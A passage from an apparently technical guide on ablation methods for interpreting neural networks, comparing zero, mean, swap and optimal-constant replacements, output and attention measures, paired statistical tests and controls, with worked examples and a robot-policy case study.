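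Suppose a level takes the values 4 and 6, and the decoder computes (z − 5)². Both values give 1, so swapping one for the other changes nothing. Mean replacement would set z to 5, which gives 0, so it would change every output even though the decoder does not distinguish 4 from 6.

Real networks contain units with this kind of distribution. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that most attention neurons in the language model RoBERTa have values centred on zero, but some do not. One of their examples has two peaks, neither at zero. They proposed replacing a neuron's value with its most frequent value, a method they call peak ablation.

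### A worked example

Let a level z take the values 4 and 6 equally often, where 6 means that the correct answer is "yes" and 4 means that it is "no". The decoder's logit for "yes" is z − 5, so the decoder gives "yes" the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(z − 5))). The loss, in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the decoder gives to the correct answer.

| Content the decoder receives | Loss when "yes" is correct | Loss when "no" is correct | Average loss | Accuracy |
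|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (6 or 4) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 100% |
| Mean (5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Random swap (6 or 4) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Zero (0) | 5.01 | 0.01 | 2.51 | 50% |

In the intact run, the logit is 1 in favour of the correct answer, which therefore gets a probability of 0.73. When the mean replaces the representation, the logit is 0 and both answers get 0.5. The average loss rises from 0.31 to 0.69, entirely because of lost information. A decoder that receives the same value for every input must give "yes" the same probability p every time. Its average loss, −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p), has a minimum of 0.69 at p = 0.5, so no constant replacement can give a lower loss.

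A random swap gives the decoder the correct value half the time, with a loss of 0.31, and the wrong value the other half, with a loss of 1.31, so the average loss is 0.81. This is 0.12 higher than with mean replacement because the decoder has lost the content and sometimes receives a wrong value, which it relies on as much as a correct one.

With zeros, the logit is always −5, and the decoder answers "no" with more than 99 percent confidence. Of the 2.19-nat rise in loss, 0.38 again comes from lost information. Another 0.12 comes from always signalling "no", since a constant 4, which also signals "no", would give an average loss of 0.81. The remaining 1.69 arises because 0 lies far outside the range of 4 to 6, so the decoder extrapolates and becomes far more confident than any real value would make it.

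Accuracy is 50 percent under all three replacements, so it does not reflect these differences. If the experimenter swapped only between inputs with opposite answers, accuracy would fall to 0 percent and the loss would be 1.31. Miller and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, where guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. Accuracy was roughly 33 percent when they replaced all of the model's components with means, but 0 percent when they used content from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. A score below chance therefore suggests that the model followed the replacement.

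The loss from misinformation also grows with the decoder's confidence, while the loss from missing information is bounded. If the logit were 10(z − 5), replacing z with its mean would still give a loss of 0.69, but random swaps would give 5.00. Li and Janson describe the extreme case, in which a completely certain classifier has infinite loss after a swap with the opposite input.

### Optimal ablation

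To measure how important a component is, Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed without that component's information. They distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. *Deletion* removes information about the input. *Spoofing* adds wrong information, which either makes the model treat the input as a different one or gives it a combination it never met in training. Both the misinformation and the abnormal input in the example are forms of spoofing.

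Their method, optimal ablation, uses the constant

a\* = argmin_a E[L(f(X, a), f(X, g(X)))]

Here L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the masked model's output distribution is from the intact model's and is 0 when the two are identical. There is no general formula for the constant a\*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

No other total replacement does less damage than a\*, the constant that minimizes average loss. Let G(a) be the average loss when every input receives the constant a. If a replacement A is random but independent of the input, its average loss is the average of G(A) over the possible values of A. Each G(A) is at least G(a\*), by the definition of a\*, so their average is too. Zeros and the mean are special cases in which A has only one value, and random swaps are the case in which A is another input's content.

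All these replacements remove all the information the level carries about the input, so if one of them does more damage than a\*, the excess must come from spoofing. The loss under a\* is an upper limit on the damage caused by missing information. That damage may be smaller, because even the best constant can cause some spoofing. The proof does not cover added noise or swaps between matched inputs, since those replacements still depend on x.

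In the worked example, a\* is 5, the same as the mean. Li and Janson show that the mean is optimal if the rest of the model is linear in the level and the loss is a squared distance. In a real transformer, a\* can be far from the mean.

They tested this on GPT-2 small, which had to complete a sentence with the correct name, by replacing one attention head or MLP block at a time. As a baseline, they used swaps with the same prompt but different names.

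| Replacement | Average added loss | Optimal constant's loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with matched swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random swap | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Matched swap | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing caused at least two-thirds of the damage from substituting the mean and almost nine-tenths of the damage from substituting zeros. The optimal constant and the matched swap cause nearly the same damage for the median component, but their averages across components differ by a factor of about eight. A minority of components must account for that gap, because a wrong name does much more harm than no name in their case.

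Random swaps did so much damage partly because the prompts had different sentence structures, so a position could receive content from an unrelated word. In a second task, the model had to complete sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. These prompts all shared one template, and random swaps did relatively little damage.

Optimal ablation also gave sharper results than noise when Li and Janson used both to locate factual knowledge in the larger model GPT-2 XL. Given prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the intact model put an average probability of 30.6 percent on the correct answer. Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowered this to 12.3 percent, and replacing them with a fitted constant lowered it to 8.7 percent, presumably because the constant carried no information about the subject. They then restored the original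 attention outputs at the last token, five layers at a time. The best group of layers recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability after the fitted constant and 20.2 percent after noise. A range of middle layers recovered an average of 1.7 percent after the constant and 7.0 percent after noise.

### Limits of a fitted constant

A fitted constant can steer the output. Suppose that "yes" is correct for 90 percent of inputs in the worked example, and that the experimenter fits the constant to the correct answers. The best value is about 7.2, which is higher than any value the level takes, and it makes the decoder answer "yes" with 90 percent confidence every time. The average loss is 0.33, barely above the 0.31 with the representation intact, even though the decoder gets every "no" wrong. Using the mean, 5.8, instead would give a loss of 0.45.

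Fitting the constant to the intact model's predictions, as Li and Janson do, reduces this problem. In the example, the fitted constant is 5.78, almost the same as the mean. But if some outputs are much more common than others, a low loss under a fitted constant is still weak evidence that the decoder does not use the level. The experimenter should check accuracy on the rare answers separately.

Li and Janson acknowledge two further limits. If a level normally carries exact information, there may be no constant that is neutral for the decoder. The constant may also activate a mechanism that the model did not previously use for the task, although they consider this unlikely for complex tasks. Since the constant consists of fitted parameters, its loss should be measured on inputs that were not used to fit it. For factual recall, Li and Janson fitted the constant on 60 percent of the data and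 tested it on the other 40 percent.

One alternative is to train the decoder to handle a missing level. Dropout, for example, sets random units to zero during training, so the decoder learns to treat zeros as missing information. Chen and colleagues similarly trained their robot policies on some examples without reasoning text. Li and Janson point out that such training changes the model under study and encourages it to store the same information in several places. It is therefore an option when building a new model, but not when trying to find out how an existing one works.

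### How the choice changes the results

Much of the evidence comes from research on circuits. A *circuit* is a small set of components that supposedly carries out a task, and its *faithfulness* is how well the model performs when an experimenter keeps the circuit and replaces everything else. The experimenter thus masks most of the model to test whether the circuit is sufficient for the task.

Miller and colleagues retested a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified for the name task in GPT-2 small. They scored the circuit by its logit difference in favor of the correct name, as a percentage of the full model's. The original study had obtained 87 percent using means. Miller and colleagues found systematically lower scores using swaps. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. When they replaced individual connections between components instead of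 whole components, the median score was well above 100 percent, so the circuit's logit difference was typically larger than the full model's.

The replacement can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are an x. One of its connections carries only information about positions, which is the same for every input. Swapping in the value from another input therefore changes nothing and makes the connection seem unnecessary, while replacing the value with zeros deletes the information and makes the connection seem necessary.

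Earlier researchers used swaps to search for the circuit but compared the results with the correct circuit for zeros, so their three search algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the correct circuit for swaps, they found that all three algorithms had recovered it perfectly.

Li and Janson found that much of a circuit's apparent failure can come from spoofing by the components outside it. With circuits of 1,000 connections for the name task, the loss under optimal constants was 32 percent lower than under matched swaps, 62 percent lower than under means and 88 percent lower than under random swaps. The circuit that humans had found also looked better under optimal constants, where the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29 percent lower. Under the other replacements, an automatic search found smaller circuits with losses 84 to 85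 percent lower.

Replacing a representation with zeros can do less damage than replacing it with its mean. Morcos and colleagues tried both on networks trained to classify small photographs, removing growing numbers of feature maps, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image. Setting the maps to zero did significantly less damage. They do not explain why, but the networks used an activation function that turns every negative value into zero, so zero may have been a common value. A unit that is 0 for nine images out of ten and 10 for the tenth has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. Setting it to 1 would pass later layers a weak signal of the pattern for every image.

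The ranking of replacement values can also change with the model and the amount removed. Pochinkov and colleagues replaced randomly chosen attention neurons in four models. The intact language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1 percent of the time. With half of the neurons replaced, its accuracy was 51.3 percent with peak values, 49.7 percent with means, 48.0 percent with zeros, and 17.9 to 27.0 percent with values from random text. In an image model, peaks, means and zeros did not differ significantly. In RoBERTa, peaks were best with half of the neurons replaced, at 52.6 percent compared with 48.7 percent for zeros, but with 90 percent replaced, zeros did better than peaks, at 11.2 percent compared with 6.4 percent.

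### What recent comparisons add

Studies from 2026 suggest that the choice of replacement matters less when an experimenter removes a few important components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits for six tasks from five language models and measured accuracy with zeros and with means in their place. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under the two replacements correlated at 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they selected the neurons. Both replacements led to the same conclusions, although removing one type of neuron circuit from the two Llama models had a smaller effect with means.

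*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for mathematical word problems. Replacing them with zeros lowered performance by 40.6 points, and replacing them with means lowered it by 36.3, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the data. Removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0 points. Neither of these two comparisons included swaps. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested swaps, zeros and means on factual recall in GPT-2 small. The first layer's MLP was the most important group under all three, though the size of the effects depended on the replacement.

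In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) ran both a necessity test and a sufficiency test on the components that contributed most to a prediction in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the selected components: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the selected components: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The three replacements differ by seven points in the necessity test, but in the sufficiency test zeros make the selected components look about ten times as successful as swaps do. Oskin attributes this to the fact that most of what the model's components write lowers the predicted token's logit. Zeros remove this effect, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model. Anyone who claims that a level is sufficient should therefore show that the result also holds with means or swaps.

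Methods for finding important components may not be interchangeable, even when there is agreement on the most important ones. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared such methods, and some gradient-based ones did well when the test used swaps but much worse when it used zeros. In *Thinking Sparks!*, preliminary experiments with means barely separated important groups of heads from others, so the study used zeros. It treats a large drop only as evidence of necessity under complete removal.

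### Which replacements to run together

The experimenter should first choose the reference set, which determines which information counts as the level's content and which as background. The mean and random swaps should then be run on the same inputs as the intact run, along with swaps between matched inputs that have different correct answers. If these swaps lower performance, a fitted constant shows how much of the drop missing information could explain. Zeros are worth adding for comparison with earlier work, but they are a good main choice only if the decoder often received zeros in training. Each replacement needs its own matched control, because one that disturbs the decoder more will lower performance more wherever it is inserted.

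The results should include the loss as well as accuracy, and for swaps, how often the output moves towards the answer for the other input. The most informative patterns are these:

| Pattern | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| All replacements do damage, including a fitted constant on new inputs | The model needs the level's input-specific content for this performance |
| Zeros do damage, but the mean and swaps do not | The decoder needs a normal value in that place, whichever input it comes from |
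| The mean does damage, but swaps do not | The mean is an abnormal value, and the decoder does not need this input's own content |
| Swaps do damage, but the mean and a fitted constant do not | The decoder reads the content but can do without it |
| Zeros, the mean and swaps do damage, but a fitted constant does not | The damage was mostly spoofing, or the constant steers the output towards common answers |
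| Swaps between matched inputs move the output to the other input's answer | The output follows the level's content |

The fourth pattern would arise in speech translation if a decoder followed a wrong transcript but fell back on the recording when the transcript contained nothing useful. An experimenter might then conclude from swaps alone that the model needs the transcript, or from a fitted constant alone that the model ignores it.

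## Measuring the change in output and attention

After running the decoder with and without an intermediate representation, an experimenter has to choose how to measure the difference. Masking can change the decoder's probabilities without changing its answer, or it can change only the decoder's attention.

### Four output measures

*Task accuracy* is the share of inputs with a correct output, or a similar score such as BLEU or a robot's success rate. The *log-probability of the reference* is the log of the probability the decoder gives to the correct output, usually averaged over its tokens. *KL divergence* compares the whole next-token distributions of the two runs. It equals Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the intact run's distribution and q is the masked run's, and it can be computed without a correct answer. For continuous outputs such as robot movements, the usual measure is a *distance* between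 the two runs' outputs, such as the root-mean-square difference.

These measures can give different results for which level matters most. Suppose a decoder chooses among three words, of which "Berlin" is correct, and the experimenter masks three levels in turn.

| Run | Berlin | Paris | Rome | Top answer | Change in log-probability of "Berlin" | KL from the intact run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
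| Intact | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Berlin | | |
| Level 1 masked | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Berlin | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Level 2 masked | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Berlin | 0 | 0.22 |
| Level 3 masked | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Paris | −0.41 | 0.08 |

Masking level 1 lowers the probability of "Berlin" by a quarter, but accuracy does not change. Masking level 3 lowers it only slightly more, and the answer changes. Accuracy depends on both how much the level contributed and how close the runner-up was. When the decoder is confident, the probability can fall much further without causing an error. For example, if "Berlin" falls from 0.99 to 0.55, the log-probability drops by 0.59 and the answer stays the same.

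Level 2 affects only which wrong answer is more likely. Masking it therefore doesn't change accuracy or the log-probability of the reference, but it produces a larger KL divergence than masking either of the other two levels. KL divergence measures whether the output depends on the level, but it is positive even if masking improves the output, so the log-probability of the reference is needed to measure whether the level helped.

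A distance between continuous outputs has no sign, and its size is hard to interpret without a reference value. The distance between two intact runs with different random noise can serve as that reference. For the robot policy of Zheng and colleagues, it was about 0.33, while zeroing the first prompt token's value changed the output by 0.238.

### Relative changes in log-probability

Some studies divide the change in log-probability by its intact value. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, did this for three small models trained on grid puzzles, in which a few pairs of grids demonstrate a rule and the model applies it to a new grid. They masked attention to one part of the prompt, five layers at a time. With ℓ₀ as the intact run's mean log-probability per token of the correct answer and ℓₘ as the masked run's,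 they reported

Δ% = 100 (ℓₘ − ℓ₀) / |ℓ₀|

A log-probability close to zero means high confidence, so the formula for relative change divides by a small number when the model is confident. Suppose one model has ℓ₀ = −0.05, about 95 percent probability per token, and another has ℓ₀ = −1, about 37 percent. If masking lowers both log-probabilities by 0.5, it multiplies both probabilities by 0.61, but the relative change is −1,000 percent for the first model and −50 percent for the second.

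Nishat and colleagues therefore compare only the sign of the effect and the layers where it occurs. On one selected puzzle, for example, masking the demonstrations in the early layers of the decoder-only model made the correct answer more likely, while masking them after roughly layer 13 made it less likely. The same caution applies when comparing one model's results on two tasks if the model is more confident on one of them. Reporting ℓ₀ and ℓₘ themselves avoids the problem.

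### Reference prefix or free generation

A decoder that generates one token at a time uses the earlier tokens to predict the next one. The experimenter can supply the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing, or let the decoder use the ones it generated.

The reference prefix makes the two runs comparable token by token. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which studies models that reason in latent tokens, uses a reference prefix for this reason. After intervening on a reasoning step, the study feeds the model the correct answer, which avoids the randomness of sampling, and averages the KL divergence over the answer's tokens. But averaging can dilute a local effect. If one token in a 20-token sentence depends on the level and its log-probability falls by 2, the average falls by only 0.1.

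The larger problem is that the prefix may contain the information the experimenter has masked. If the reference translation so far is "She moved from Paris to", the decoder can use the prefix instead of the transcript to identify the subject as a move between cities. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) describes an extreme case in systems that turn recordings of brain activity into text. Several depend on the reference prefix for their reported scores, and some score about as well when random noise replaces the brain recording.

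In *DiLaDiff*, Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues (2026) measured how a decoder's reliance on a latent, a compressed representation of the whole text, varies with the amount of correct text visible. The decoder uses the latent to help fill in hidden tokens at any position. Averaged over all amounts of visible text, it recovered 69.4 percent of the hidden tokens, compared with 45.2 percent for a similar model without the latent. When almost everything was hidden, only the model with the latent could still reconstruct the text reasonably well. Cross-attention to the latent also contributed more as more tokens were hidden. Masking this latent would probably have a much smaller effect when most of the correct text is visible than when the decoder starts from a blank sequence.

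Free generation removes this bypass but lets small errors compound. If masking lowers the chance of a correct token from 100 to 99 percent at each step, and errors are independent, 37 percent of 100-token outputs will be entirely correct. In practice, one wrong token makes the following ones more likely to be wrong.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two procedures can give opposite results for the same model. The method it studies compresses a text into a single input vector, fitted so that an unmodified language model reproduces the text from it. Three Llama models got 99 percent of the tokens right with the reference prefix, but less than half a percent right when they generated freely. The errors in free generation were concentrated on the first two tokens, and the models almost never recovered from them, whereas the reference prefix had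 corrected each mistake before the next prediction.

In another comparison, with texts of 1,568 tokens, the average was 99.96 percent with the prefix and 40 percent in free generation, without the prefix. The standard deviation in free generation was 49 points, as we would expect if four texts in ten came out perfectly and the rest failed almost entirely, in which case the average does not describe a typical output.

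It therefore makes sense to test both with the reference prefix and in free generation. A drop with the reference prefix shows that the level supplies something the earlier output does not. If performance drops only in free generation, either the reference prefix supplied what the decoder would have taken from the level, or a small change compounded. To tell these apart, the experimenter can find the first token at which the masked output differs from the intact one and compare the two distributions there. Both runs have the same output before that token, and the decoder wrote it itself. A large difference between the distributions means the level mattered for that choice, whereas a small one means two tokens were nearly tied and the later differences mostly follow from the switch. The first output token is especially informative because there is no earlier output from which the decoder could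 recover the masked information.

### Subtracting the shift that rescaling predicts

Under score masking, the remaining attention weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − m), where m is the total weight on the masked level before masking, even if the decoder does not respond to the missing level. A change in attention is therefore not enough to show that the decoder responds.

In the earlier example, masking level A should raise the weight on level B from 0.3 to 0.75. Suppose the experimenter masks A at every layer, and B's weight rises to 0.85 at a later layer that had the same weights before masking. Rescaling accounts for 0.45 of the 0.55 increase, and the remaining 0.10 is a changed response. This remainder must be zero at the first masked layer, which is a useful check on the code.

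The subtraction has to come before any averaging, because each head gives a different share m to the masked level. In this example, neither of two heads responds to the mask:

| | A | B | Rest | B after masking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

An experimenter who rescaled the averages would expect B to rise to 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. The observed average is 0.47, so they would wrongly attribute the difference of 0.27 to a changed response. Averaging over output positions or inputs can cause the same error.

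A genuine remainder does not show that the decoder is using B to compensate for the loss of A, because masking A also gives later layers an unusual input, which can shift their attention in any direction. Masking an equally large set of unrelated tokens shows how much of the remainder comes from this disturbance alone. To find out whether the extra attention to B affects the output, the experimenter has to mask B as well and measure the output again.

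### Attention mass and causal effect

Even in the intact run, the layers where a token receives most attention need not be the ones where it affects the output. For example, the compressed vectors of Tarasov and colleagues have two measurable effects, letting the model reproduce a text and making it worse at other tasks. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62 percent without the vector and 41 percent with the vector placed in front of the text, even though the text was still there.

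The vector received 20 to 60 percent of the attention in some layers, so it looked like an attention sink that was drawing attention away from the text. To test this, Tarasov and colleagues applied score masking to the vector in three ways: at one layer at a time, from the first layer to a chosen layer, and from a chosen layer to the last.

| Layers where the vector is masked | Reproducing the text | HellaSwag |
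|---|---|---|
| One early layer | Much worse | No worse, sometimes slightly better |
| One late layer, where the vector gets most attention | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| The first several layers together | Much worse | Back to the level without the vector |
| Late layers together | | Still low until the mask reaches the early layers |

The damage thus comes from masking the vector in the early layers, where it receives less attention. Removing a token with 60 percent of the attention multiplies each remaining weight by 2.5, yet doing so in a late layer hardly affected either task. Masking the vector in the late layers together rules out the possibility that each layer was dispensable only because the others did the same work. By the late layers, the vector had presumably already changed the vectors at other positions. Two other models, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, showed the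 same pattern.

The experiment also shows why one output measure may not be enough. The decoder needed the vector in the early layers to reproduce the text, but it did better on HellaSwag without the vector there. An experimenter who measured only one task would have missed the opposite effect on the other.

Measuring how concentrated attention is also does not establish whether a decoder relies on a representation. Nishat and colleagues measured the entropy of attention, which is low when a few positions receive most of it. Their masking experiment found that the decoder in their encoder–decoder model depended on the demonstrations over roughly layers 3 to 17. The entropy measure could not have revealed this because, for that model, they computed it only over the positions of the new grid.

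### What attention maps can suggest

Attention maps can still suggest which masking experiments to run. Olak, Boccato and Ferrante (2026), in *Decoding the decoder*, trained a model on recordings from electrodes in the speech motor cortex of a participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who was attempting to speak. An encoder processes the recordings, and two decoders cross-attend to its output, one producing phonemes (speech sounds) and the other producing words. The model got 14.3 percent of phonemes and 25.6 percent of words wrong.

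In the later encoder layers, attention divided the recording into short segments. The phoneme decoder usually attended to a small region within a segment and moved forward through it. The word decoder spread its attention over a whole segment or a few neighbouring ones. Olak and colleagues looked through all 880 validation trials and found similar segments throughout. They call these observations qualitative and do not treat them as a definitive account of the mechanism.

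The maps show where each decoder's attention went, and that the two decoders distributed it differently over the same encoder output. They do not show that the phoneme decoder uses only local brain activity, because a vector at one position may contain information from elsewhere in the input, as in the Dyck path model. They also do not show how much the word decoder depends on the segments it attends to, since it can predict words from the ones it has already produced.

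If the phoneme decoder depends on local segments, masking its cross-attention to one segment should damage the phonemes produced there and leave most others intact. Masking an equally long segment elsewhere should not affect the phonemes at the first segment. Replacing the first segment's stretch of the recording before it enters the encoder would then show whether the information was local too. If phonemes far from the replaced stretch also became worse, the encoder must have spread the information across segments.

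### Paired runs

The intact and masked runs should use the same inputs, so that differences in input difficulty do not affect the comparison. For correct-or-incorrect outcomes, the standard comparison is McNemar's test. Let b be the number of inputs solved only in the intact run and c the number solved only in the masked run. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, explains that inputs with the same outcome in both runs do not help show which run is better. If masking has no effect on accuracy, each of the other b + c inputs is equally likely to favour either run. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

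If the intact model solves all 40 inputs and the masked model fails on 16, then b = 16 and c = 0, and p = 2 × 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.00003. This is strong evidence of an effect, but its size remains uncertain because the exact 95 percent interval for the loss runs from about 25 to 57 percentage points. If the masked model fails on only one input, p = 1, but the interval runs up to about 13 points, so the masked level could still matter for one input in eight. Five failures give p = 0.06, and p falls below the usual 0.05 threshold only with six or more.

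When both b and c are reasonably large, a simpler formula is enough. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the change in accuracy and its standard error for n inputs as

Δ = (c − b)/n, SE = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

and the 95 percent interval as Δ ± 1.96 SE. If masking breaks 30 of 400 outputs and repairs 18, Δ is −3.0 points and the interval runs from −6.4 to +0.4. In that study, which compared models before and after fine-tuning, the paired standard errors were 18 to 91 percent as large as unpaired ones. The formula fails when few outcomes change. For the single failure in 40, it gives an interval from −7.3 to +2.3 points, which understates the possible loss and includes a gain that is impossible when the intact model has solved everything. An exact method, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval used for the figure of 13 points,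 avoids both errors.

Log-probabilities and distances need a different confidence interval from yes-or-no outcomes. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers the bootstrap as one option. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the inputs with replacement, recomputes the mean paired difference each time, and takes the interval from the spread of the results. It should resample whole inputs rather than single tokens, because the tokens of one output depend on each other.

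### The noise floor

Two runs can also differ when nothing is masked, and this difference is the *noise floor*. Sampling is one cause, but fixing the random seed may not remove all of the variation. Repeated runs of Zheng and colleagues' robot policy disagreed on 7 to 11 percent of episodes because the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can vary.

A total can stay nearly the same between runs even when the noise floor is high. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested whether models reject flawed items. On one set of 18, the model Opus 5 rejected 9 in the first run and 8 in a repeat, but the two runs agreed on only 11 items. An experimenter who counted changed answers would find 7 changes in 18 without having masked anything. Accuracy hides these changes because they go in both directions and mostly cancel. KL divergence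 and distances are never negative, so noise adds up in them, and only the excess over the noise floor is evidence of reliance.

The noise floor matters especially when the experimenter has selected inputs that the intact model solved. Some of those successes may have been lucky, so a second intact run might fail on two or three of the 40. One failure under masking would then be within the noise, and the experimenter should compare the 16 failures with the repeat run instead of with a perfect score.

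### Equivalence margins

A claim that masking makes no difference needs its own test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a paper on whether compressed models perform as well as the originals, points out that with few enough inputs no difference is detectable. A study can support the claim by stating an *equivalence margin*, the largest change that would still count as negligible, and testing whether the true change is smaller.

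The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one for a loss at least as large as the margin and the other for a gain at least that large. If both can be rejected at the 5 percent level, the experimenter concludes that the change lies within the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90 percent interval lies within the margin. For one failure in 40 inputs, the upper end of that interval is a loss of about 11 points, so the data would support a margin of 12 points but not one of 5. To rule out a loss of 5 points, the experimenter would need at least 59 inputs and no failures. Ruling out a loss of 2 points would take at least 149, also with no failures.

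The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models that differed in their internal routing. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. The experimenter should fix the margin before seeing the data and give a reason for it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the typical variation between annotators. In a masking experiment, a natural reference is the drop in a positive control, where the decoder must use the level. For example, an effect could be called negligible if it is smaller than a tenth of that drop.

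Very large samples can make even a trivial effect statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) has more than eleven thousand paired trials, so it reports the narrowest margin that the data support. This is informative, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that a margin taken from the data only rules out effects larger than that margin. It does not show that smaller effects are negligible, and if the margin is wide, the result is inconclusive.

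*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), on a benchmark for models' tendency to agree with the user, separates its confirmed null results from its unresolved ones. It confirmed one null result using 196 items and a margin of 4.5 points fixed in advance. For the same model in a multiple-choice format, with fewer items, the data could only exclude effects larger than 15.2 points, so the study lists that comparison as unresolved.

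## When masking lowers performance: lost content or a broken input

Masking can lower performance for reasons other than removing information the decoder needed. The replacement may be unlike any input the decoder was trained on. Masking may also change the format of the sequence or the position from which the model computes its output. It may remove computation steps along with the content, or masking any other part of the same size might lower performance just as much. Several of these explanations can apply at once, and each has its own control.

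| Explanation | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | Put the correct content back into the damaged run | Performance recovers |
| Unfamiliar input | Use a realistic replacement, or briefly fine-tune the model with the gap | The drop shrinks |
| Changed format or readout position | Take the content out and reinsert it unchanged by the same route | Performance drops anyway |
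| Lost computation steps | Fill the place with equally many tokens that carry no content | The drop shrinks |
| General damage | Cut something else of equal size, and try the same cut on an unrelated task | The drop is about as large |

Filler tokens can control for lost steps, but they are also unfamiliar to a model that wasn't trained with them. Research on latent reasoning tokens solves this with a pause-token baseline, a separate model trained with fillers.

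### An episode plan in a robot policy

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *CoTinyVLA*, applied several interventions to a small robot policy of the same name. The policy receives an instruction, the robot's current pose and eight recent images from each of two cameras, one viewing the whole scene and one on the robot's wrist. At the start of an episode it writes a PLAN, an ordered list of subgoals. Before every group of eight actions it writes a THINK, which gives the current step of the PLAN, the state of the gripper and the next movement. A small network called the action head then computes the eight actions from the model's vector at a fixed position after this text.

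The test used 40 simulated episodes, 20 each from the Spatial and Goal tasks of the LIBERO benchmark. The unmodified policy succeeded in all 40, and every intervention started from the same episodes.

| Intervention | Spatial | Goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Empty PLAN | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| PLAN for another task | 75% | 35% | 55% |
| PLAN and THINK removed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

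With an empty PLAN, the policy failed in 16 episodes, although it still had the instruction and both cameras. McNemar's test gives p < 0.001, so chance does not explain the drop. The policy may have failed because it lost the PLAN's content. It may also have failed because it never saw an empty PLAN in training, or because emptying the PLAN, which is typically about 43 tokens long, removed computation.

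When given a PLAN for another task, the policy failed in 18 episodes. Such a PLAN keeps the usual format and roughly the usual length, so an unfamiliar format or a loss of computation steps cannot explain these failures. The result supports the view that the policy depends on the PLAN's content, but it does not show that the policy needs that content, because a wrong PLAN can also mislead it. The two interventions differ by only two episodes, which is too few to rank them. McNemar's test gives a p-value of at least 0.5 for that difference, however the individual failures overlap.

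The actions changed moderately. The median distance between the intact and altered groups of actions was 0.73 to 0.85, and their cosine similarity was 0.96 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. An empty PLAN changed the actions about as much as a wrong one did. Small deviations can add up over an episode, so a modest change in each group of actions could still lead to many failed episodes.

Emptying the PLAN may have lowered performance partly through THINK, which the model writes after the PLAN. When the PLAN was empty, the step number in THINK moved backwards in 13.0 percent of the action groups on Spatial tasks, compared with 0.8 percent in the intact runs. The 40-point loss therefore reflects the PLAN's total effect, including its influence on THINK. To isolate the direct effect, an experimenter could keep the THINK text from the intact run and alter only the PLAN.

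Removing the PLAN and THINK together caused every episode to fail, but this result is the hardest to interpret. Besides the texts, the removal eliminates the computation steps that produced them and changes the position from which the action head reads, so Lee and colleagues limit their conclusion to the readout pathway. Damaging the format does not always cause total failure. When a 48-token limit cut off 28 percent of the reasoning texts, the policy still succeeded in 90 percent of Spatial episodes. A better test of whether the missing content matters would replace only the words and keep the markers, length and readout position the same.

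Two further controls would clarify the PLAN results. Inserting a PLAN from another episode of the *same* task would show whether replacing the text lowers performance even when the content is right. When the PLAN comes from a different task, scoring the robot on that task as well as the original would show whether it followed the wrong PLAN or simply failed.

### Why the larger loss on Goal tasks is informative

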